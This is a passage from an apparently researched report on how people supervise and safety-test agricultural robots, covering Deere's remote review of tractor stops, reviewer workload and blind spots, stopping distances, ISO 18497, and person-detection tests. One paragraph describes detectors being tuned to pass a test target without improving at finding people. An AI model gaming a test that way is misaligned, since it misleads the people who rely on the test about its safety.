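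The median piece is 100 m for the first robot and 10 m for the second. The farmer could make the second robot nearly self-sufficient by fencing off the corner, but fencing off an area would not help the first. A supervisor who watched only the first half of the second robot's run would wrongly conclude that it never needs help. In the forests, too, the safety operators stepped in often but only in some parts of the missions. Mattamala and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full distribution as well as the mean.

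The number of interventions also depends on how long the operator waits before helping. Suppose a robot stalls six times on a 700 m route and would free itself after 5, 8, 12, 20, 40 and 90 seconds. An operator who waits 10 seconds will step in four times, giving a mean of 140 m between interventions. One who waits 30 seconds will step in twice, for a mean of 233 m, and one who waits a minute will step in once, for a mean of 350 m. The count also depends on how researchers group the operator's commands. Mattamala and colleagues merged commands within 10-second windows into one intervention, partly because their operators reacted differently.

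*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by showing 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per recording. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot more time to recover. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next. Help from novices was not significantly better than leaving the robot alone, and in one of the four tunnels the robot explored more by itself than with human help. These results show that an intervention doesn't prove the robot needed one. However, the study had only five experts and allowed only one intervention per recording, so it can't show how far an intervention count from a real field would shift.

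A count of interventions would be more useful if it recorded what kind of help the robot needed. *ADAPT* (2025), which describes a driverless forklift for construction sites, sorts 25 interventions by whether an ordinary site worker, a trained forklift operator or a robotics engineer could resolve them. About a quarter needed the forklift operator. A farm could tolerate many interventions that an ordinary worker can resolve, but even a few that need an engineer could stop work for days.

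### One forest for one year

Most field trials are far shorter than the one in Quebec. In *Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing* (2026), researchers had about two hours in an English vineyard on one day in November, and changed the robot's settings between runs. On its successful run, the robot stayed an average of 0.14 m from the center of the row. The vines had no leaves or grapes, so the trial couldn't show how the robot would do in summer.

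The longer trial revealed changes that would not show up in a two-hour visit. Bushes up to 2 m high grew over a route that had been clear in winter. The robot used about twice as much power on tracks in winter as on wheels in summer, and battery failures ended three deployments early. At −25 °C, one camera began producing only overexposed images. A farmer who bought a robot after a summer demonstration would discover such problems only after putting it to work.

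A year at one site is a small sample. The team spent 35 days in the field, with as few as three recordings of a route per season, so one unusual snowfall can shape the result for a whole winter. The robot also switched from wheels to tracks when the snow came, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the season from the effect of the tracks. The seasonal comparison leaves out spring for lack of data, although many farmers plant then and thawing ground is likely to be softest. The researchers also favored wide forest roads, because checking the robot's position required a clear view of the satellites.

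For these reasons, Boxan and colleagues present their results as trends and don't name a best method. More sites would show which trends are general. *ALFRED* (2026) describes a second year-long campaign, in which a robot with an arm recorded a forest in Edinburgh from June 2025 to May 2026. The researchers chose the forest as a stand-in for farmland and have since tried a newer version of the robot in crop rows.

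## Deployed machines: how a few people supervise many robots

Commercial robots run without a researcher present, so someone else has to decide what to do when one stops. John Deere's driverless tillage tractor is the best-documented example. Nearly all the public information about it comes from the company, its dealers or reporters who interviewed them, and there appear to be no independent measurements of how well the supervision works.

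### From an unknown object to a restart

Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes the early version, based on an interview with Gaurav Bansal of Blue River Technology, a Deere subsidiary:

1. Six pairs of cameras watch the area within about 10 m of the tractor, and software processes their images three times a second.
2. A neural network labels each pixel as ground, sky, tree, large object or the tool behind the tractor.
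3. If there is an unknown object within the 10 m, the tractor stops.
4. The tractor sends images to several people, who review them independently.
5. If they all call it a false stop, they restart the tractor. This takes about 23 seconds in total.
6. If the object is real, the farmer gets an alert and can either steer the tractor around it through an app or come and move it.

According to Miller's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, the software that triggers the stop classifies images in about 100 milliseconds and runs on the tractor, so stopping doesn't depend on a connection. For the human review, Deere used SparkAI, a New York startup it bought in March 2023. The Robot Report explains that SparkAI combines the answers of several trained people with those of decision software. When the reviewers cleared a stop, the farmer wasn't notified at the time but got a report at the end of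 the job.

Kramer (2026), in *What We’ve Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviews Tyler Zima of RDO Equipment, a Deere dealer, who gives a newer account. What happens now depends on the cause of the stop:

| Cause | What happens next | What the farmer does |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | The tractor restarts when the air clears | Nothing |
| Water | The tractor stops, or works around it if the puddle is small enough | Depends on the water |
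| Object it can't drive over | Blue River receives five pictures and decides whether the tractor can go around | Often nothing |
| Person or vehicle | The tractor stays where it is | Returns to the field to restart it |

Accounts differ on who sends a tractor around an object. Zima says Blue River gives the go-ahead, but Kramer sums this up as the farmer's choice, made by phone. Deere's Michael Porter also told AgriNews in 2025 that farmers can tell the tractor to go around. Perhaps both happen. The difference matters because Bansal's reviewers only cleared false stops. If reviewers now also route tractors around real objects, people who have never seen the field are deciding how an 18-tonne machine moves through it.

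Zima doesn't say how many people look at the pictures or whether they all have to agree, so the 2022 rule may have changed. John Deere describes obstacle alerts and live video on its product page but doesn't mention the reviewers. The rule for people and vehicles protects against a reviewer's mistake only if the software or a reviewer first recognizes the person or vehicle. Under this rule, somebody also has to go out to the stopped machine, which has its own dangers.

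PTx Trimble's OutRun, a rival kit that fits some Deere and Fendt tractors, seems to leave more to the farmer. According to the company's *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm*, the tractor stops for an object in its path and sends an alert, and the farmer can override the stop. The company mentions live video from all sides but no outside reviewers, so the farmer presumably clears every false stop alone. One advantage is that the farmer knows the field, including whether a dark patch by the gate is always there.

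OutRun also comes in a version that carries grain away from a combine harvester. PTx Trimble's *OutRun Retrofit Autonomy Kit* says that the combine's driver controls it from an iPad, at speeds of up to 15 miles per hour. The driver can supervise it much more closely than a tillage tractor is supervised, because the driver is in the same field and can often see the cart, but must also operate the combine.

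### The arithmetic of false stops

The difficulty of a reviewer's job depends mainly on how often a tractor stops for nothing and how often it stops for a person. Neither company appears to publish these rates, how often reviewers disagree, how often they restart a tractor wrongly, or how many machines each reviewer covers. Even the 23 seconds is a company figure from 2022, when Deere was preparing to ship just over ten of the tractors.

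The following rates are therefore invented. Suppose each tractor makes two false stops per hour and stops for a real person once in 1,000 hours. That is 2,000 false stops for every real one. At 23 seconds each, the false stops take up 46 seconds of a reviewer's time per machine-hour, so one person reviewing constantly could cover about 78 machines (3,600 ÷ 46).

Nobody could run a service that way, because stops don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 23 seconds, the average wait before a review starts is

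wait = 23 seconds × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

where the load is the share of the hour that the reviewer spends working:

| Machines per reviewer | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 50% | 11 seconds |
| 70 | 89% | 97 seconds |
| 78 | 99.7% | 57 minutes |

The wait would climb to the last figure over a very long shift. With 70 machines, each tractor would already lose about four minutes an hour to false stops. These figures assume one reviewer per stop. If two people each spend 23 seconds on every stop, each pair can cover at most 78 machines, so the company needs twice as many reviewers.

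Real stops also come in clusters, because a dry, windy afternoon affects every tractor in the county. Reichenberger (2025), in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, reports that debris blowing past the cameras stops the tractors. Jahmy Hindman, Deere's chief technology officer, says farmers who have used the system for several seasons now set their boundaries and driving lines to suit the wind, and Reichenberger says they drive straight into the wind or with it instead of across it. Zima warns that a tailwind can keep dust in front of the machine, making it stop and restart repeatedly. He says the tractor stops when dust covers about 70% of the cameras' view, and that on some days it's better to drive by hand.

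Zima's customers also adapt their fields. They drive around each boundary to record it, then simplify the shape by cutting off any corner that would take fewer than about four passes, which they till themselves. This is a sensible way to improve a specification because it removes the places where the machine is most likely to need help. But good results from these fields don't show how the tractor would perform in an awkwardly shaped one.

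### Why a second reviewer may add little

Using several reviewers is supposed to catch the mistakes that one person makes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each reviewer fails to notice a person in 5% of the pictures that contain one. Under Bansal's rule, the tractor restarts only if everyone misses the person. For two reviewers, the probability is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

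If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both miss the person in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the pictures. But they look at the same pictures. Suppose dust hides the person in 4% of them, so both reviewers always miss those, and each independently misses about 1% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses about 5% overall, so adding the second only lowers the miss rate to about 4%, and a third would help even less.

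If a person is near a tractor once every 1,000 machine-hours, independent reviewers would wrongly restart a tractor near someone once every 400,000 machine-hours, and reviewers with shared blind spots would do so once every 25,000. For a fleet of 100 tractors that each run 300 hours a year, that is one wrong restart in about 13 years with independent reviewers, and one in ten months with reviewers who share blind spots. A wrong restart may not cause a collision, because the cameras are still working and the person may move, but the cameras would be recording through the same dust.

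Requiring agreement also produces more false alerts. If each reviewer wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of false stops, two independent reviewers will pass on about 2% of them, or 40 false alerts for every real person. A farmer would then get one false alert per 25 machine-hours, compared with 50 without any reviewers. With or without reviewers, almost every alert about a possible person would be false, and a farmer who learned this might start to clear them without looking carefully.

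Laboratory research suggests that this is a real danger. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search images for tools in a task modeled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. The participants weren't professional reviewers, and a person in a bare field may be easier to spot than a tool in a cluttered bag. However, a reviewer in the tractor example would see a person in only one stop in 2,000, 20 times less often than the rarest tools appeared in that experiment. If rarity raised each reviewer's miss rate to 30%, two independent reviewers would still both miss 9% of people.

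Airport screening partly remedies this problem by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images. A tractor company could do the same with pictures of people in fields. A reviewer who handled 100 stops an hour and saw one test picture for every 50 real ones would see 300 test pictures in 150 hours. If the reviewer caught all 300, the true miss rate for such pictures would very likely be below 1%. The test pictures would have to include dust, darkness and people half hidden by stubble, or the test would cover only easy cases. Deere may already do something like this, but its public descriptions don't mention it.

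### How many machines one person can manage

Reviewers only look at pictures. The farmer has to deal with everything else, including clogged tools, empty fuel tanks and people in the field. Robotics researchers estimate the largest number of robots that one person can manage, called the fan-out, like this:

fan-out = time a robot can work alone ÷ time the person spends on each request + 1

Mattamala and colleagues' forest robot needed help about every 150 seconds, usually for less than 20 seconds, so the formula gives 150 ÷ 20 + 1, or about eight robots. But an operator switching between robots first has to work out what has gone wrong. If that takes an extra minute, the fan-out falls to 150 ÷ 80 + 1, or two whole robots. The formula also assumes that robots never need help at the same time, so the true number would be lower.

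On a farm, the time a farmer spends travelling to a tractor can matter more than the time spent deciding what it should do. Zima suggests that autonomy makes little sense unless the farmer can leave the tractor for at least two hours. Suppose each tractor runs for two hours between visits and each visit takes 30 minutes, mostly travel. One farmer could then manage at most five tractors, or three if the fields were farther away and a visit took an hour. Letting somebody deal with an obstacle remotely therefore helps a lot, even if the decision takes just as long. Zima says a tractor can go around an object while the farmer is 400 miles away.

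RDO reports that its customers covered 13,000 acres autonomously in 2025, with four tractors in spring and seven in fall. In its figures for roughly 70 days of fall fieldwork, almost half the days had at least five hours of autonomous running, not necessarily continuous, and a few had more than 12. These figures don't show how often the tractors needed help, since on days with fewer autonomous hours a farmer may simply have chosen to drive. Zima also describes a customer who came home from his daughter's volleyball game to find that the tractor had kept running for three or four hours. The story illustrates what farmers want from the system, but a dealer has good reason to pick a favorable example.

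John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* says that one person can manage multiple autonomous machines, but gives no number. The company says farmers can also do other work at the same time. In Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025), Porter describes farmers directing the tractor from a phone while operating another machine. Their attention is already divided when an alert arrives, so a fan-out based on someone who only supervises would be too high for them.

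Outside farming, some companies already have each remote operator watch 20 or more sidewalk robots, as *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes. In Seoul, one such robot covers 99.2% of its route alone, but staff still steer it through every crosswalk and jam. On a 1 km trip, the remaining 0.8% is 8 m, which could be a single crosswalk. The percentage of distance is therefore a poor measure of how often a person has to pay attention. A remote operator in a city also can't usefully be compared with a farmer who has to drive to a field.

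Teleoperation is at the other extreme, with one person continuously controlling one robot from a distance. In *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management*, Udekwe, Seyyedhasani and Qadri (2025) simulated two vineyard jobs, treating diseased vines and surveying zones of known yield. A person on foot finished 43 to 48% faster than a person driving a robot. Most of the gap came from speed, as the simulated person walked at 1.4 m per second and the robot drove at 0.9. At equal speeds, the difference was only 9 to 12%. The simulation shows that teleoperation of this kind saves no labor, though it didn't measure attention. Udekwe and colleagues conclude that teleoperation has to be justified by other benefits, such as keeping people away from hazards or recruiting workers who can't come to the vineyard.

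### Who gets help first, and what robots learn from it

When several robots need help at once, the order in which a supervisor helps them affects how long they stand idle. Suppose two tractors have stopped, and one needs five minutes of a farmer's time while the other needs 30. If the farmer starts with the quick job, the tractors stand idle for 5 and 35 minutes, or 40 in total. Starting with the slow job makes that 30 and 35 minutes, or 65 in total. A reasonable rule is to start with the job that saves the most idle time per minute of work, unless one of the machines might hurt somebody.

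Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, developed a more general version of this for robots that also learn. Their system gives each robot a priority score based on whether it has broken a safety constraint, how uncertain it is about its next action, and how likely it is to fail. People take over the robots with the highest scores, and the whole fleet trains on what those people do. In simulations with 100 robots, the method achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward relative to human effort as the alternatives. The researchers also tested it on four real robot arms that pushed blocks, with two remote supervisors. The result suggests that choosing which robots to help can matter a great deal, but pushing blocks on a table is far simpler than working in a field. The method also depends on robots estimating their own uncertainty, which weed detectors in new fields did only imperfectly.

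Deere's tractors avoid part of this problem by stopping before anyone has to help. A stopped tractor loses time while it waits in the queue, but it doesn't become more dangerous. A robot that keeps moving while it waits for advice needs a much faster answer.

Learning from interventions can then reduce future requests. In the simplest version, the robot records what its sensors detected and what the person did, and engineers retrain it to copy the person. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refined this by weighting the person's corrections more heavily and the robot's actions just before them less, since those actions probably led to the trouble. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised the success rate by 27% on real robot arms and by 8% in simulation.

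Both studies took place in settings where the supervisor could see mistakes quickly. On a farm with sparse supervision, unseen damage goes uncorrected, and the robot learns from it as if it were good work. Unnecessary interventions cause the opposite error. The novices in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study tended to step in too early, and a robot that learned from them might become unable to handle situations it could otherwise have managed.

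### Whether cleared stops make a machine less careful

Each time a tractor stops, Deere can also upload the image to train its software, if the farmer permits it. Miller gives the example of birds, which the early tractors kept stopping for. To prevent these false stops, Deere created a class called "floaters," and the tractor now keeps going when it detects one. The specification therefore now includes the assumption that the bird will fly away. That is usually right, but a bird on a nest may stay, and so will chicks that can't fly yet.

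The larger concern is that the images are biased toward false stops. Engineers can use these pictures to make the tractor stop less, but when the tractor misses an obstacle it doesn't stop, so there is no such picture unless it hits something. As a partial safeguard, software on Deere's tractors also looks for new and interesting images while they are driving, but the number of missed obstacles it finds isn't public.

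As with weed detectors, the mix of training images also affects the probabilities the software assigns. Suppose a vague upright shape appears in 20% of pictures with a person and 1% of pictures without one. If half the training pictures contain people, a calibrated detector will give such a shape a 95% chance of being a person. If the training pictures are an unfiltered set from the tractors' stops, with one person per 2,000 false stops, it will give the same shape a 1% chance. A tractor set to stop when the probability exceeds 50% would stop with the first detector and drive on with the second.

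Engineers can solve this by setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is, as in the sprayer example. If hitting a person is 10 million times as bad as a false stop, the tractor should stop when the chance of a person is one in 10 million, so a 1% chance is far more than enough. Training on cleared stops therefore doesn't have to make a machine less careful, but it does if engineers leave the threshold where it was or judge the software mainly by how long it runs without stopping.

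That second mistake would be easy to make, because false stops annoy customers every day and missed detections are rare. Zima says the tractors stopped for many things they shouldn't have in 2024 and improved enormously by the fall of 2025. Either better recognition or less caution would produce that improvement, and running time can't be used to tell which it was. At an assumed 20 acres per hour, RDO's 13,000 acres would take about 650 hours. If the tractors met one person per 1,000 hours on average, they would probably not have met anybody in that time. I know of no public evidence that Deere's tractors have become worse at stopping for people, but a season of smooth running isn't evidence that they haven't. Deere would have to measure missed detections separately, with staged tests or labeled images, each time it updated the software.

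### When the connection is weak

Remote supervision also needs a connection, and many fields have a poor one. La Rocca, Guennebaud and Bugeau (2025), in *To What Extent Can Current French Mobile Network Support Agricultural Robots?*, modeled robots working on 14.6 million hectares of French farmland, using the masts of the operator with the widest coverage. They calculated the share of this land where the network could support the robots:

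| What the robots send or receive | Data rate per robot | Existing network | After upgrading existing masts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to satellite positions | 0.012 Mbps | 83% | No upgrade needed |
| Basic video | 1 Mbps | 53% | 70% |
| High-definition video | 3.8 Mbps | 32% | 52% |
| Video for software that runs off the robot | 9 Mbps | 13% | 38% |

The first row depends mostly on coverage, and the 17% of land left out has no usable signal in the model. The other rows depend on how much data robots can upload at once. With the study's figures, one sector of a mast that has only long-range, low-frequency 4G can carry at most 20 × 1.45 × 0.3, or 8.7 Mbps, of uploads. The researchers assume that other users take a fifth of it, which leaves about 7 Mbps. In an area that can extend 4.5 km from the mast, that is enough for six or seven robots with basic video or one with high-definition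 video, but not for a robot that needs 9 Mbps.

These results come from a model, not field measurements. La Rocca and colleagues used only one of France's four operators and assumed that every robot in a sector might send video at the same moment, so the model understates what the networks could support. However, they left no spare capacity for bursts of traffic, although network planners often reserve half, and this makes the estimate more optimistic. The robots in the video scenarios work a strip only 2 m wide, so a region needs many of them. Large tractors with wide tools would need fewer video streams for the same land.

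Deere's five pictures need far less data than continuous video. If each picture were 200 kilobytes, an invented but plausible size, all five would take 8 seconds to send at 1 Mbps. Two stops an hour would use less than 0.5% as much data as an hour of basic video. A supervisor who gets only pictures can't watch for problems that the tractor hasn't detected, such as a clogged tool, but the system can work in many more places. Zima says Deere's kit also includes a Starlink satellite connection for farms without another network, which removes the need for the masts.

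Links still fail sometimes. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) covers an industry report in which the technology company Hexagon calls for machines that process information on board and keep operating safely when the connection drops. A Deere tractor decides locally when to stop, so a lost link shouldn't affect that decision. But nobody could review the pictures, so a false stop that normally lasts 23 seconds could last until the signal returned or the farmer drove out. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether a tractor with no link keeps tilling, finishes its pass or stops at once.

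Stopping at once would be safest in most places but could waste whole nights in a field with patchy coverage. Continuing until the next obstacle would get more work done, but the farmer could not stop the tractor remotely in the meantime. A farm could reasonably choose differently for a fenced field and one with a footpath across it.

The farmer also has to know when the tractor loses its connection. Zima tells customers they needn't keep checking their phones, because they will get an alert if the tractor stops. But a tractor without a connection can't send an alert, so if none arrives, the tractor may be working well or may have stopped hours ago. The usual engineering solution is for the machine to send a brief signal every minute or so, and for the app to sound an alarm when the signals stop.

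## Safety tests: people and animals near working machines

A farm can protect people from a driverless machine by keeping them away from it or by having the machine detect them and stop. Most farms need both, and both depend on assumptions about how people behave. The tests rely on many of the same assumptions, so a machine can pass and still endanger somebody the testers didn't think of.

### Keeping people out and detecting them

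An exclusion zone works if people know where it is and stay out, and if the machine stays inside it. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* that even heavily automated farms usually have workers on site and loose perimeters, and that workers should keep clear of a driverless tractor but don't always do so. A fruit picker has a good reason to cross into the next row, and a child who lives on the farm may play in the field.

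Detection works if the machine recognizes a person early enough to stop, whatever that person is doing. In an orchard, people crouch, bend over, climb ladders and stand partly inside the trees. Someone who falls may lie in the weeds with nobody nearby to help. Adam and colleagues report that the riskiest case for a robot treating strawberries with ultraviolet light is a person who approaches unnoticed from the side while the robot changes rows. That person may only be walking around the end of a row.

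A stalled machine poses a separate risk because people walk up to it. A farmer may be clearing a clogged tool when the machine restarts because the dust has settled or a remote reviewer has cleared the stop. A draft test for driverless tractors covers part of this risk. It was developed by a group at the OECD, the intergovernmental organization that also runs international tractor test codes. According to *Agricultural Robots with Safety Issues* (Silleli, 2026), testers halt the tractor, leave it ready to start, and put an obstacle in its hazard zone, the area where it could hit someone. The tractor passes if it stays still. The test is voluntary, and slides from the OECD (2025) show that the group was still refining the scope of its work in December 2025.

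### How far a machine travels before it stops

Suppose a machine moving at speed v needs t seconds to detect a person and apply its brakes, then slows at a constant rate a. It covers v·t before the brakes act. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The second term grows with the square of the speed, so a machine that goes 40% faster needs nearly twice the braking distance.

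This matters for John Deere's tractors. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025), the second generation can sense objects 24 m away, up from 16 m. The same upgrade lets the machines drive 40% faster and pull tools twice as wide. Deere's reaction times and braking rates aren't in that account, so the following example assumes 0.6 seconds, 2 m/s² and a rise in speed from 5 to 7 m/s:

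| | Slower, 16 m range | Faster, 24 m range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the brakes act | 3.0 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance | 6.3 m | 12.3 m |
| Total stopping distance | 9.3 m | 16.5 m |
| Distance to spare | 6.8 m | 7.6 m |
| Time to spare | 1.35 s | 1.1 s |

The range grew by 8 m, but the extra speed used up 7.2 m of that. The last row shows how much time the machine can lose after a person comes within range and still stop soon enough, and that time has shrunk. At the old speed, the new cameras would have left almost 15 m to spare, so in this example Deere would have used nearly all of the safety gain to raise productivity. That may be sensible, since a tractor that was safe enough before is about as safe now, but "50% more range" would be a misleading description of the change in safety.

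Slippery ground lengthens stopping distances. If the machines can decelerate at only 1 m/s², the slower one stops in 15.5 m, just within its detection range, but the faster one needs 28.7 m and can't stop in time for a person it first detects at 24 m. A heavier tool could also increase the stopping distance.

People also move. A draft of the main international safety standard, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), gives 1.6 m/s as a walking speed for adults. The faster machine takes 4.1 seconds to stop, in which time somebody walking toward it covers 6.6 m, so it needs to start reacting at 23 m. If a person steps out from behind a tree 1 m from its path, it has about 0.6 seconds, and its brakes haven't yet started to act. Better cameras can't help with a person they can't see, but a lower speed can. Deere's orchard sprayer travels at 2.5 miles per hour and would stop in about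 1 m under the same assumptions. (California's proposed class of light, slow robots would make speed part of the rules.)

### What ISO 18497 requires

The international standards body ISO has a four-part standard for automated farm machinery. Part 2, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers obstacle protection systems. A manufacturer that relies on such a system has to guard against four errors: failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it, and misjudging its location.

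The document lists 18 typical causes of missed or late detection. Crops or dust may hide a person, low sun may blind the camera, or the person may be the same color as the background. A thermal sensor may miss someone whose temperature matches the air. Uneven ground may tilt a laser scan into the soil or the sky, as snowbanks tilted the radar on the robot in Quebec. ISO states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and that both the manufacturer and the operator need to know its limits.

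The system is also required to prevent anyone from adjusting it beyond the manufacturer's limits. This rule is useful because frequent false stops may tempt an owner to lower the sensitivity. Doing that to a person detector could kill somebody, whereas doing it to a spot sprayer can leave a farmer with weeds.

The 2022 draft of Part 4 names five methods of checking: inspection, measurement, physical tests, simulation, and analysis of how the design might fail. Someone then has to judge whether the chosen tests were appropriate and whether the risk fell as much as intended. The manufacturer's risk assessment determines which hazards are significant enough for the rules to apply.

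The standard contains principles more than pass/fail criteria. Part 2's annex on detection performance is "informative," meaning it gives advice, not requirements. The annexes on human bodies, test objects and example procedures in the final Part 4 are also informative. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard while testing with different targets in different crops. ISO allows stricter standards for particular types of machine. The standard excludes forestry, public roads and any machine made before it came out in July 2024.

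### Cylinders, dummies and people

The usual test target is a plastic cylinder with a smaller one on top. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), a protocol from a European robot-safety project, gives the dimensions from the 2018 edition of the standard. The target is 80 cm tall, filled with water and painted matte olive green. The green makes it hard for a camera to distinguish from plants, and the water presumably makes it reflect radar somewhat as a body would. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), who compared the test protocols of Japan and France in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, write that the target represents a seated person.

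Japan's protocol for tractors uses this obstacle to represent both people and objects. France has a separate test for people, which agrifoodTEF's *ARPA 4* describes as a service for manufacturers. The robot drives through artificial crop rows toward a mannequin while a laser tracks its path and speed. In Britain, the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) has two procedures, the *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* and the *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (both 2025).

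| Test | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, tractors | Standard green obstacle | Stays still in front of or behind the tractor |
| France, people | Heated child-sized dummy | Stands, lies along the path or lies across it |
| Britain, stopping | Adult-sized dummy | Stands still or rolls into the path on a trolley |
| Britain, detection | Dummies and live adults | Stands, with some people partly hidden or carrying things |

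The French test has the strictest requirements for posture, and the British detection test has the strictest for clothing and concealment. None of the published descriptions mentions a person on a ladder. In the British stopping test, the moving dummy enters the robot's path 5 seconds before the robot arrives, which is longer than even the 7 m/s tractor in the example above needs to stop. A person stepping out from between two trees may enter the path only one second before the robot arrives.

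The test conditions are often easy as well. The British stopping test calls for firm, dry ground and, for robots that use cameras, light of 100 to 1,000 lux. COVR's sample report for a morning in May lists 10,000 lux, so the British range doesn't cover ordinary daylight or a low sun shining into the lens. COVR recommends testing in a wider range of light and weather, and repeating the test on whatever ground gives the longest braking distance. A separate French test uses a chamber that produces fog and rain, but Piovaccari and colleagues describe it as using the standard obstacle, not the child dummy.

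The COVR protocol notes that testers can't use the standard obstacle with a camera system in vegetation taller than the obstacle, because the camera can't see it. Corn grows well past the obstacle's height of 80 cm, so testers can't run this test in the fields where a person is hardest to find. The protocol adds that it is safer not to run robots in vegetation about as tall as a person, which would rule out much summer work.

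Like any proxy reward, a test target can be optimized for without improving what it stands for. If engineers add pictures of green cylinders to a detector's training set, the machine may pass the test without getting any better at finding people. A detector that recognizes people very well might fail because it correctly classifies the cylinder as something other than a person. A laser system that stops the machine for any solid object is less prone to this problem. For a camera with a learned detector, the British approach of including real people is probably the better check, and the robot can stay parked while they walk around it.

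### Finding people in orchards and tall crops

Pezzementi and colleagues ran the most detailed of these person-detection tests. They drove a tractor through a Florida orange grove and a pickup truck through a Pennsylvania apple orchard, filming 11 people in various outfits and positions. They used a mannequin for falls and for people lying in the row. The resulting benchmark has 76,662 labeled images that contain a person and about 19,000 that don't.

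They then trained several detectors on the orchard images. The table compares the best of three methods designed for city streets with the team's own method, which also uses a wide area around each possible person. The figures are average miss rates:

| Person in the image | Best street method | Team's method |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% visible | 39% | 33% |
| 30 to 70% visible | 59% | 53% |
| Less than 30% visible | 93% | 83% |
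| Large (roughly under 10 m away) | 27% | 31% |
| Medium (roughly 10 to 20 m) | 41% | 29% |
| Small (roughly over 20 m) | 70% | 52% |
| Standing, crouching or walking | 41% | 37% |
| Lying, falling or on a ladder | 81% | 59% |

(The paper's text gives the team's method better results for small and heavily hidden people than its table does, so those two rows are less certain.)

These rates overstate how often a tractor would fail to detect a person, for two reasons. A detection counts as a miss if the box fits badly around the person, even though it could still stop the tractor. The rates are also for single images. At 5 miles per hour and 7.5 images a second, a tractor takes about 34 images while it covers 10 m, and it needs to detect the person in only some of them. But the misses aren't independent. A person lying in tall weeds in one image will still be there in the next, so 34 images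 may improve the chance of detection no more than a few independent ones would.

False alarms limit how far engineers can lower the miss rate. The averages cover settings that produce between one false detection every two minutes and nearly one per second. Even the lowest rate would stop a tractor 30 times an hour, so a real system has to wait until a detection appears in several consecutive images. Waiting for four in a row at this camera speed adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time, or another 2.8 m of travel at 7 m/s.

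The choice of training images had a large effect. The team's method found 13% of the people in unusual positions when trained only on orange images and 38% when trained only on apple images. This is probably because about one apple image in six showed someone lying, falling or on a ladder, compared with one orange image in 17. Adding thousands of city images made the detector slightly worse overall. Expecting a person detector built for cars to work among trees would be the same mistake as moving a weed detector from soybean to cotton.

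Detectors have improved greatly since 2017, so these percentages are out of date. The order of difficulty probably still holds, because even humans had trouble finding the mostly hidden people in a single image.

Another approach is to train a detector only on empty scenes, so that nobody has to collect pictures of every possible obstacle. The software learns what a clear row looks like and flags anything else. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) applies this idea to a French weeding rover that drives at up to 1.2 m/s. The researchers trained the detector on 5,400 images of clear rapeseed rows, then tested it in rapeseed and in corn, which was not in the training images. The obstacles were mostly objects such as tarpaulins, fence posts and hoses, with only occasional people. Good overall results could therefore hide poor detection of people, so a buyer would want separate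 results for people.

### Working beside a robot

For some jobs, neither protection works in its simple form, because the robot has to come within arm's reach. Peng, Vougioukas and colleagues (2022), in *A Strawberry Harvest-Aiding System with Crop-Transport Collaborative Robots*, ran tray-carrying robots among pickers during a commercial harvest. Pickers normally walk each full tray to the edge of the field. With one robot for every three pickers, the time pickers spent not picking fell by 60% and harvesting efficiency rose by about 10%, gains that an exclusion zone around the robots would have prevented.

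Those figures measure productivity, not how close the pickers let the robots come or how that distance changed. Evidence on distance and familiarity comes mainly from indoor research. In *Living with Robots* (2007), Koay, Syrdal and colleagues had 12 people meet a robot repeatedly over five weeks, and people generally let it come closer as they got used to it. Farm workers could plausibly do the same, although a small indoor robot is very different from a tractor. If a picker keeps 3 m away in the first week but 1 m away by the end of the season, a safety test based on first-week behavior will no longer reflect how close the picker gets to the machine.

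Nobody appears to have published a season-long study that records both how far farm workers stay from the machine and how much they trust it. Such a study would need to cover what happens after a failure as well as after weeks of smooth running. A worker who has seen the robot stop for people a hundred times has good reason to trust it in the same conditions, but much less reason to trust it in fog.

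### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Animals make specification harder because somebody has to decide which ones a machine should stop for. Willy Pell, Blue River's chief executive, told Vision Systems Design that a moth in the lights could once halt a 40,000-pound tractor at night, because nobody had thought to include insects in the training images. It is easy to decide that a tractor should ignore moths, but a rule to ignore all small animals would also cover young hares.

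The best safety experiments involve garden machines. A robotic lawn mower's specification typically covers the lawn's edge, the grass height and the working hours. Many owners run their mowers at night, when hedgehogs feed. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues drove 18 models of mower at dead hedgehogs of four weight classes, each in three positions. Every model had to touch an animal to detect it. None detected hedgehogs weighing less than 200 g, which are still dependent on their mothers.

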